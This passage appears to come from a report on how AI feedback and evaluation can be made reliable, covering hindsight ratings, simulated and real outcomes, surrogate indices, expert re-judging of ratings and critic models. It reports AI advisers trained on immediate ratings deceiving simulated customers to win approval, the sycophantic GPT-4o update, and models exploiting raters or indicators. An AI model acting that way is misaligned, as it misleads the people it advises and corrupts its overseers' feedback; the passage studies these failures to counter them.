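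The researchers gave each choice a utility score that did not depend on the ratings. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Any other choice scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. In one scenario, a customer needed an 8K television, and two of the three options were 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper of these scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The third television cost $1,010, and its resolution was missing from the table. An adviser trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it was 8K, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 television.

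As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Hindsight ratings reversed the fall. The final results for Llama-2-7B on shopping, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

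PPO has the model write new answers throughout training and scores them with a reward model, while DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. No choice scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

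| Adviser trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected nothing else would have no reason to prefer either adviser. But customers of the adviser trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were imaginary, and the "outcome" was a message about one feature. The experiment therefore shows that people lower their ratings when they learn that an adviser misled them, but not how they would rate a television after using it for a year.

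### How much of the future a rater needs to see

A hindsight rating covers only the consequences that have appeared by the time the rater gives it. Liang and colleagues prove that the missing part shrinks as the rater waits longer. They treat utility as a sum of rewards over time and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the rater sees N steps and every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the comparison of two outputs can be off by at most

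(r_max − r_min) × (γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + …) = γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, total utility can be at most 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

The theorem extends this to the rater's choices. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational rater, who prefers the better of two outputs with probability σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), Δ is the difference in utility and β measures how reliably the rater responds to it. If B is the error bound above, a rater who sees N steps prefers the better output with a probability between σ(β(Δ − B)) and σ(β(Δ + B)). As N grows, B goes to zero, and the rater's choice probabilities approach those of someone who has seen every consequence.

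The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the discount factor. If late harms matter nearly as much as early ones, say γ = 0.99, the error after 50 steps can still be 60 out of a maximum of 100. The theorem also assumes that the rater sees the true consequences and values them correctly apart from random slips, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a simulator shows the wrong consequences.

### Whether simulated outcomes are enough

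Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator is good enough. If the simulator never sees the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser tells the customer, so the adviser gains nothing by distorting the truth. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with the adviser's own model, Llama-2-7B. Under PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

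The argument holds for persuasion, but an adviser can gain from a simulator's mistake without influencing the simulator, by steering customers towards options that it overrates. Suppose laptop P is worth 0.5 to a customer and laptop Q is worth 0.2, but the simulator wrongly predicts that Q will last for years and values it at 0.8. Training will then favour recommending Q, even if the adviser describes it modestly. If the adviser and the simulator are the same model, the adviser probably overrates Q too (a shared error, in the terms of the earlier model), and the simulated future will confirm its advice.

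The shopping experiments were a mild test of this objection, because success depended on a feature listed in a table. A simulator has far more room for error when it predicts how a laptop ages or how a career change works out. Simulated hindsight therefore protects well against exploits that raise the rater's hopes, but only weakly against false beliefs that the simulator reproduces.

### Scoring outputs on real outcomes

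Forecasts are the simplest case because the outcome doesn't depend on what the model said. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket that had already been settled, so there was no need to wait for outcomes. The model could search the web, but only for material published before each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). The difference could easily be chance, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports more accurate forecasts after training on settled events.

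A developer can't test advice against past outcomes this way, because outcomes depend on how people act on the advice, and past customers acted on different advice or none.

When a maintainer approves an AI agent's code by merging it into a project, later changes in the project's history show how well the code held up. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which developers removed agents' code at about the same rate as human code but corrected it 1.49 times as often. Many faults like the one in Answer B would eventually appear in that history.

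Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, compared the scores research ideas received before and after they were carried out. Experts first scored ideas from people and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to other experts, who carried them out and wrote short papers. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the human ideas. The AI ideas had scored significantly higher at first and scored lower afterwards, though with 43 projects the later difference may be due to chance. The later scores are still ratings, but they are based on experiments that had been run.

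In medicine, several recent studies have compared ratings with what happened to patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where a tool built on GPT-4o warned some clinicians about possible mistakes. All the clinicians who used it and answered a survey said it had improved their care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the records showed 22% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, and independent physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That rate is 12% lower, which is consistent with the physicians' ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with so many visits, the outcome was too rare to confirm or refute the ratings.

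Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a randomised trial in the same network of clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and judged the notes from clinicians with the tool to be better. For instance, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A very large benefit is therefore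 unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a clearer conflict between kinds of evidence in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. They liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement when they compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. For ethical reasons, nobody treated patients according to either plan, so the tests measured the patients' condition rather than the effect of following a plan. The test results still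 support the view that the feedback improved the notes more than the medical decisions.

Personal advice can also please people without helping them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Participants answered questions about their well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that an AI system tuned to seek a relationship with its user lifted people's mood during conversations by 2.53 percentage points more than a system tuned to avoid one. Over a month, this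 brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

### Late, missing and misleading outcomes

Outcomes often arrive too late to train the system that caused them. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time because newer models may do better. Obtaining outcomes also costs money. In Si and colleagues' study, experts spent about 103 hours on each idea, within a three-month window. At the study's pay rates, executing and reviewing one idea cost about $2,850, not counting computing.

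Developers can use only outcomes that arrive quickly, but this changes what they measure. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a forecasting model every day on questions due to be settled the next day. Over five days, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because it could not retrieve their answers at collection time. If questions with slow answers are harder, the model gets less practice on hard questions.

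A developer usually sees outcomes only for advice that someone followed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dishwasher to 100 people. Sixty buy it and 54 of them are happy, so the advice appears right 90% of the time. The other 40 notice that it won't fit their kitchen, and only eight of them would have been happy with it, so the advice is right for 62 of the 100. Without a record of kitchen sizes, the shop can't correct the 90% figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same complication for judges and other decision-makers who know things that aren't in the data.

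Abaluck and colleagues avoided part of this problem by offering the three laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms even if nobody had ordered them, so they could count infections that both the health worker and the language model had missed. A shop has no equivalent way to find out how happy people would have been with products they didn't buy.

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead, because advice is rarely their only cause. In the Kenyan trial, the raw odds of treatment failure were 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it, but adjustment reduced this to 0.77. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other group, while another contributed 90 and 585. A developer who compared only the raw rates would have seen a slight sign of harm, although the adjusted analysis leans towards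 benefit. Randomly assigning individual users to different versions of a system avoids most of this imbalance, but detecting a small effect takes many users. For rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

Some harms are never recorded. Korom and colleagues found no case in the clinics' safety reports in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but a report exists only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a more active search. Physicians read 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a similar tool in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations had reached the clinicians' final notes. These figures come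 from an earlier period and concern harmful advice rather than injured patients, so they don't refute the safety reports, but they show why an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

The harm may also occur outside the activity the developer measures. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks, some of whom regularly discussed personal problems with a flattering AI system. The harm named in the title affects conversations with other people, which ratings of the chatbot would not measure.

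### Using early indicators

Developers who can't wait for the final outcome may use an early indicator instead. Medical researchers have used counts of CD4 immune cells this way in HIV studies, and technology companies use experiments lasting two weeks or less to estimate long-term effects, as *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) notes. A formula that predicts the final outcome from early indicators is called a surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) notes that companies sometimes just use the short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-term effect.

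Suppose a shop knows from past sales that 85% of buyers who keep a product for 30 days are satisfied after a year, compared with 10% of those who return it. With the old chatbot 10% of buyers return their purchase, and with the new one 6% do. The predicted satisfaction is

Old chatbot: 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 10% = 77.5%

New chatbot: 0.94 × 85% + 0.06 × 10% = 80.5%

After a month, the shop can announce a three-point improvement. But the new chatbot may have reduced returns by telling unhappy buyers that a fault is normal. If only 80% of those who keep the product are now satisfied after a year, the true figure is 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 10% = 75.8%, so the chatbot has made things worse.

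*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the conditions that rule out such mistakes. The method needs a fair comparison between the people who used each version, and it also needs surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's early indicators and background, knowing which version they used doesn't help us predict their final outcome. The reassuring chatbot violates this, because a buyer who kept the product is less likely to be satisfied if that chatbot advised them. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) warns that the estimates can be biased when surrogacy does not hold. Comparability means that the link between indicator and outcome is the same in the old data and the new. It could fail if the shop learned the link from sales of kettles and applied it to laptops.

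An immediate rating is itself an early indicator, and in Liang and colleagues' study with people it failed the surrogacy condition. The two advisers received nearly identical immediate ratings, with a similar spread, yet customers of one did much worse than customers of the other. Knowing which adviser a customer had used therefore helped a great deal in predicting the outcome, even when the rating was already known.

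Developers can partly test an indicator by checking, in past experiments that ran long enough to reveal the final outcome, whether early effects on the indicator predicted later effects on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) discusses this kind of test for pre-release evaluations of language models. But a good result shows only that the indicator worked for past changes. A system trained to improve the indicator may find ways to raise it that no earlier version used.

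### Applying the check to Answers C and A

Suppose 200 people buy a product on advice like Answer C, and 90% approve of the advice right away. After 30 days, the shop asks them whether the product meets the need they described before the conversation. The shop records the need beforehand because persuasive advice may change what people remember wanting. Only 120 buyers reply, and 54 of them (45%) say yes.

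The 80 who didn't reply may differ from the rest. If none of them is satisfied, the true share is 54/200 = 27%, and if all of them are, it is 134/200 = 67%. Even the higher figure is well below the 90% who approved at first, so many early approvals were mistaken. To find out whether the advice was at fault, the shop can randomly send some customers to a version that makes no promises it can't support and compare the two groups after the same 30 days. Product returns would give a faster answer but miss buyers who keep a disappointing purchase because returning it is a nuisance.

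None of this helps much with Answer A. Someone who believes the invented statistic in the political essay doesn't discover the error by using it. They may repeat it to friends who agree with them, and a month later they will probably rate the essay as highly as before. A simulator that predicted their future accurately would predict the same high rating. Even if the essay influences their vote, the election result depends on millions of other votes, and the results of any policy depend on much else besides. Future events can't show whether the statistic is true, as they can with a forecast, because it describes something that has supposedly already happened. People will discover the error only if somebody looks for the source and finds that it doesn't exist.

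## Having experts re-judge a sample of ratings

In adjudication, a better-informed judge rates an output again, and the developer uses the second verdict to replace or check the first. For example, a developer can pay someone to look for the source of the statistic in Answer A. Doing this for every output would usually cost too much, so experts re-judge a sample, and the developer uses their verdicts to estimate how inaccurate the remaining ratings are.

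### What makes the second judgment better

An expert adjudicator usually has several advantages over the first rater: subject knowledge, more time, access to sources, and no knowledge of the first verdict. These advantages help with different errors. Anyone with a search engine could find the fault in Answer A. Finding the fault in Answer B takes time and enough knowledge to think of trying a large input. Hiding the first verdict keeps the adjudicator from deferring to the rater.

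A developer who hires specialists may therefore be paying for expertise when the raters need more time or information. The answer key for the QuALITY reading questions, for example, came from people who had unlimited time. In the Nigerian clinics, physicians who had examined the patients were less impressed by the revised care plans than physicians who had read only the notes. Since both groups had medical training, the difference probably came from what they could observe.

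To find out which advantage matters, a developer can randomly assign ordinary raters to receive either more time or both more time and sources, then compare both groups with experts on gold items. If time and sources close most of the gap between ordinary raters and experts, experts aren't worth their price for that task.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people who had time and sources but lacked subject knowledge and had already seen the answer under review. The 106 participants, all UK freelancers, each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the probability of each option, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final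 estimate. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants got 74% right without the list of suggested questions and 73% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer without doing any research. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, their confidence in its answer increased further after the research. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer, which they took as support for it. The list was only moderately useful. Experts judged that 39% of the questions it suggested for the wrong answers would help a non-expert find the truth.

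Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. The experiment can't isolate this cause, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before researching the question. The easily found sources on those 12 questions may also have been misleading, in which case people who had never seen the answer would have gone wrong too. A third group that did the research before seeing the answer would help separate the two explanations. The researchers caution that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts.

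Recchia and colleagues also warn about an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On its factual questions, accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all. They suggest that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. An adjudicator who works this way can have a good overall score and still add nothing on the outputs that are hard to judge.

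### How to run an adjudication

A random sample, drawn from rejected as well as approved outputs, shows how often raters err overall. A targeted sample concentrates on suspicious outputs, such as those on which two groups of raters disagreed. It finds more errors per hour of expert time, but the developer must weight the results before estimating an overall rate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs look suspicious. Experts judge 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000, and they reverse 30 verdicts in the first set and 10 in the second. They have reversed 20% of the verdicts they examined, but the estimate for all outputs is

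0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) gives conditions under which a developer can choose which outputs experts label and still get a valid test of whether a model update has made things worse. The developer must decide whether to request an expert label before seeing the label, and every output eligible for review must keep some minimum chance of selection. An AI judge can then help choose the outputs, because a bad choice wastes expert time but doesn't invalidate the result. The method requests no labels for cases where the old and new models agree. A developer who audits raters can't skip the cases where the raters agree, because shared errors occur on outputs that all the raters approve.

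At least two experts should judge each output independently. They should not know the original rating, each other's verdicts, which version of the system wrote the output, or why it is in the sample. An expert who knows that an output looked suspicious will expect to find a fault.

Each expert writes down a verdict and the reasons for it before any discussion. Discussion can clear up misreadings, but the developer should keep the original verdicts because one expert may have swayed the others. The most useful reasons are those that someone else can check, such as "the cited report does not exist" or "the program runs out of memory on a million rows".

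### Correcting 10,000 ratings with 200 expert verdicts

A small expert sample can correct the average of a much larger set of cheap ratings:

Corrected average = cheap average + mean of (expert rating − cheap rating)

The average of the cheap ratings covers all the outputs, while the mean difference between cheap and expert ratings covers only those that experts re-judged. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building better AI judges. The developer measures the judge's bias and subtracts it from the average. The method works equally well when the cheap raters are people.

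Suppose ordinary raters approve 80% of 10,000 outputs, and experts re-judge a random 200. The experts reject 28 outputs (14%) that the raters had approved and approve 4 (2%) that the raters had rejected. The corrected approval rate is

80% + 2% − 14% = 68%

We can find the standard error by counting each withdrawn approval as −1, each added approval as +1 and each unchanged verdict as 0. The mean is −0.12, so the variance is 0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The standard error is √(0.1456/200) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 73%.

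The sample also gives a false positive rate, which is the share of expert-rejected outputs that raters had approved. If raters approved 160 of the 200 outputs and experts rejected 64, including 28 that raters had approved, the false positive rate is 28/64, or 44%.

The 200 expert verdicts alone would also give an estimate of 68%, but with a standard error of 3.3 points. Adding the non-expert ratings therefore reduces the error about as much as 100 more expert verdicts would. Another million non-expert ratings would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample.

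The correction applies to the average and doesn't identify the errors among the other 9,800 outputs. The expert sample can also miss rare exploits. If an exploit occurs in 0.5% of outputs, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. Because training can change how often raters are fooled, the developer needs a fresh expert sample for each new version of the system.

### How much expert work a cheap judge can save

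Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculate how far cheap ratings can reduce the need for true labels. They consider yes-or-no verdicts and random samples. If ρ is the correlation between the cheap verdicts and the true ones, cheap ratings can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is 0.39, so the maximum is about 1.6. The simple correction achieves 1.5, and giving the original ratings somewhat less weight brings it close to the maximum. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the particular task.

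Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are. The multiplier is then at most 2, however many ratings the developer collects from the judge. A developer who would need 400 expert verdicts without the judge still needs at least 200 with it.

An example with 100 answers shows why such a judge helps so little. Suppose the system gets 10 of them wrong and the judge makes at least 10 errors in judging all 100. If the judge correctly rejects 6 of the wrong answers, it misses the other 4, so at least 6 of its errors are rejections of correct answers. At least half of its rejections are therefore mistaken, and this holds however many wrong answers it correctly rejects.

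The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. For a judge that makes half as many errors as the system, a more general version of the theorem gives a limit of 4. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain was nearly always below 2. The clearest exception was when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses, and it also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the system they rate.

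High agreement with experts doesn't rule out a large bias either. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a system's score by up to 15 points. In the example above, the raters agree with the experts on 84% of outputs but overstate approval by 12 points. A judge can even rank systems in reverse order. This can happen when it grades against its own answers and every system gets right all the questions it does, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so a more accurate system can score lower.

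Agreement may also be much lower than 85%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with users' preferences in 68% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbots. If each of the two positions wins about half the time, 68% agreement corresponds to a ρ² of 0.13, so GPT-5.2's verdicts could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 13%. The users' preferences also contain errors.

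### How often experts agree and what they cost

Expert verdicts can differ widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, below the 0.40 that the researchers describe as the usual minimum. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong verdict could do the most damage.

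The correlation could be low partly because the responses were similar in quality, which leaves little real variation for the psychiatrists to agree about. But some pairs of psychiatrists also differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and similar responses can't explain that. Psychiatrists disagree about patients too. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, agreement on diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

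In science and essay writing, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared non-experts and AI judges with expert graders:

| Task | Non-experts' average error | GPT-4.1's average error | Non-experts' time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 16% of the scale | 13% | about 6 minutes |
| Biology answers | 19% of the scale | 12% | about 5 minutes |

Only three non-experts graded each task. After adjustment for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's advantage on biology could be due to chance, while its advantage on essays remained significant. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts. A developer with a good rubric may therefore do better to use an AI judge for the cheap ratings and spend the savings on experts. However, agreement with expert grades on average doesn't show that the judge resists exploits, especially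 once a model is trained to win its approval.

Experts' rates vary too much to give a general cost for re-judging. As an example, if two experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 200 outputs, the work takes about 133 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, this costs about $13,300, or $33 per verdict. In the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, an ordinary rating of a reading question cost between $1.50 and $3.

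Repeating the exercise for every new model is also difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, relies on expert evaluators and acknowledges that another group would produce different numbers. Its developers also lose access to the original experts over time, so they can't score newer models on quite the same standard. The standard error of 2.7 points in the earlier example accounts for the random choice of 200 outputs but not for the choice of experts.

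### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts can notice a problem and still fail to stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

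The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, the company ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

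OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the model over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began returning users to the earlier version.

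OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The case supports expert review, because the testers noticed something that didn't show up in user approval. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how reliable their unease is as a warning.

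A more formal expert review could have made the testers' unease harder to dismiss. Experts could have compared a random sample of replies from both versions, without knowing which version wrote each reply, and recorded the faults they found. They might have found, for example, that the new version endorsed twice as many bad decisions, which would have been stronger evidence than a feeling. This would have worked only if the experts had recognised the flattery as a fault, and a vague instruction to judge quality might not have led them to do so.

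### Where expert judgment fails

The correction formula treats expert verdicts as the truth. If the experts in the earlier example also wrongly approved 10% of all outputs, the true rate would be 58% instead of 68%. The standard error would still be 2.7 points, because it doesn't include errors that the experts make consistently.

Some of these errors come from the limits of a whole field. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. A panel of such clinicians might agree that a reply is safe even though they have little ability to tell. Other errors occur when experts work just outside their specialty. A heart surgeon may know enough about drug interactions to feel confident about an answer they aren't equipped to judge. The developer should therefore match experts to individual outputs and let them decline to judge.

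Fluent technical writing can mislead specialists as well as lay readers, because correct terms and a familiar structure usually indicate competence in a specialist's field. In the study by Si and colleagues, an AI agent's research ideas lost their initial advantage over human ideas once experts carried them out. Style has less influence when adjudicators are asked to test a claim rather than just read it.

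Experts can also tire, since judging 200 outputs at 20 minutes each takes one expert about 67 hours. Short sessions help, and a random order keeps the verdicts experts give when tired from all falling on the same version of the system. The developer can also show each expert a few outputs twice, once early and once late in the work, to detect whether their standards have drifted.

### Answers B and D under adjudication

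Suppose two software engineers independently review Answer B, the program that fails on large inputs, and each has a 60% chance of testing it on one. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. Experienced engineers can still miss bugs, since paid contractors miss some that critic models catch. But once one engineer reports the input that breaks the program, the other can run it and see the failure, so they don't need to vote.

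Answer D is much harder to catch because the specialists have learned the mistake too. Suppose 90% of them believe it, and three independent specialists judge the answer. The probability that all three approve it is 0.9³, or about 73%. In another 24% of cases, two approve and one objects. A majority vote therefore accepts the false claim about 97% of the time.

Written reasons are more useful to the developer than votes. If the developer investigates every objection instead of counting votes, the chance of exposing the mistake rises from 3% to as much as 27%. Even unanimous approval can provide a lead if the specialists list their assumptions. When all three cite the same textbook result, the developer can ask someone from a neighbouring field to check the original evidence for it. This helps only if that person hasn't learned the same mistake and the evidence is in a form an outsider can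 assess.

### Whether experts have authority on questions of value

Having an expert re-judge a rating is easiest to justify when the expert corrects a fact. Many ratings also involve value judgments, such as how firmly a chatbot should urge a distressed person to seek help. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) maintains that expert ratings remain the standard for AI judges in areas that involve such judgments, including safety and mental health.

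One argument for this view is that experts know more about the consequences. A psychiatrist may have seen that warm, agreeable replies feel helpful but keep anxious patients from facing what they fear. Professionals also work under duties of care that ordinary raters don't have. Neither point shows that experts are right about how to weigh safety against a patient's freedom to choose, since a patient may understand all the risks and still weigh them differently.

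Jafari and colleagues provide evidence that professional training doesn't settle such questions. When the psychiatrists explained their ratings in interviews, one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and a third stressed cultural context. The researchers conclude that averaging the scores erases these positions, and they recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement.

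The disagreement may still be partly factual. If nobody knows whether a firm instruction makes a suicidal person more or less likely to seek help, two psychiatrists with the same values can recommend different replies. Better evidence about outcomes would then bring them closer. Interviews with three people can't show how much disagreement would remain, so they don't support the claim that no further data could resolve it. The study does show that being a psychiatrist doesn't guarantee the right verdict on these questions.

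Experts therefore have a strong claim to correct ratings that rest on mistaken facts or predictions, and a weaker claim to replace the raters' values with their own. A developer can use the experts' written reasons to report the two kinds of correction separately. Suppose 10 of the 28 approvals that experts withdrew in the earlier example were for outputs they considered accurate but too blunt. Without those 10, the experts withdraw 9% instead of 14%, and the corrected approval rate is 73% instead of 68%. Which rate is better depends on who should decide how blunt the system may be.

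## Using critic models to argue against approved outputs

An expert can show that Answer B is wrong by finding the large input that breaks it, but experts are expensive. A critic model, which a developer has trained or prompted to find faults in an output and report them to the rater, can try to find such an input for far less money. Because the critic shows the rater where to look, it can expose an error that remains in every rewording of the output, if it finds the fault and the rater recognises it as one.

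### The before-and-after reversal test

The rater first judges an output and records a verdict. A critic then presents its strongest objection, and the rater records a second verdict. A reversal is an approval that the rater withdraws at this point. The developer runs the test on gold items and calculates two rates:

R(wrong) = reversed approvals of wrong outputs / all approvals of wrong outputs

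R(right) = reversed approvals of right outputs / all approvals of right outputs

Raters who give in to every objection have a perfect R(wrong) of 100%, but their R(right) is also 100%, so their reversals can't be used to tell which outputs are wrong.

Some raters change their minds on a second look even without an objection. The developer should therefore send a random half of the approved outputs back unchanged, as in an invariance test, and subtract the reversal rate in that half from the rate in the half sent back with objections. Raters also need to know whether the critic objects to every output or only to those it rates as wrong. If it objects selectively, an objection is itself some evidence of a fault.

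### Why most reversals can be mistaken

Suppose a critic has an R(wrong) of 60% and an R(right) of 10%, and raters have approved 1,000 outputs, of which only 10 are wrong:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at first | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Reversed after the objection | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| Still approved | 4 | 891 | 895 |

Only 6 of the 105 reversals (5.7%) are correct. The critic is six times as likely to overturn a wrong approval as a right one, but there are 99 times as many right ones. In terms of odds,

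Odds that a reversed output is wrong = odds before the objection × R(wrong)/R(right)

which gives 10/990 × 6 = 6/99. With this critic, a reversal is more likely to be correct than mistaken only if more than one approved output in seven was wrong to begin with. If 400 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same critic would produce 240 correct reversals and 60 mistaken ones. An experiment on hard problems, where many answers are wrong, can therefore make a critic look much more useful than it would be on ordinary work.

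The reversals still have some value at the low error rate. Discarding all 105 outputs cuts the share of wrong ones from 1% to 0.45%, but it also removes 99 good outputs. A developer can instead have an expert review the 105. At the $33 per verdict assumed earlier, this costs about $3,500, compared with $33,000 for all 1,000 outputs, but it doesn't find the four wrong outputs outside the 105.

### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

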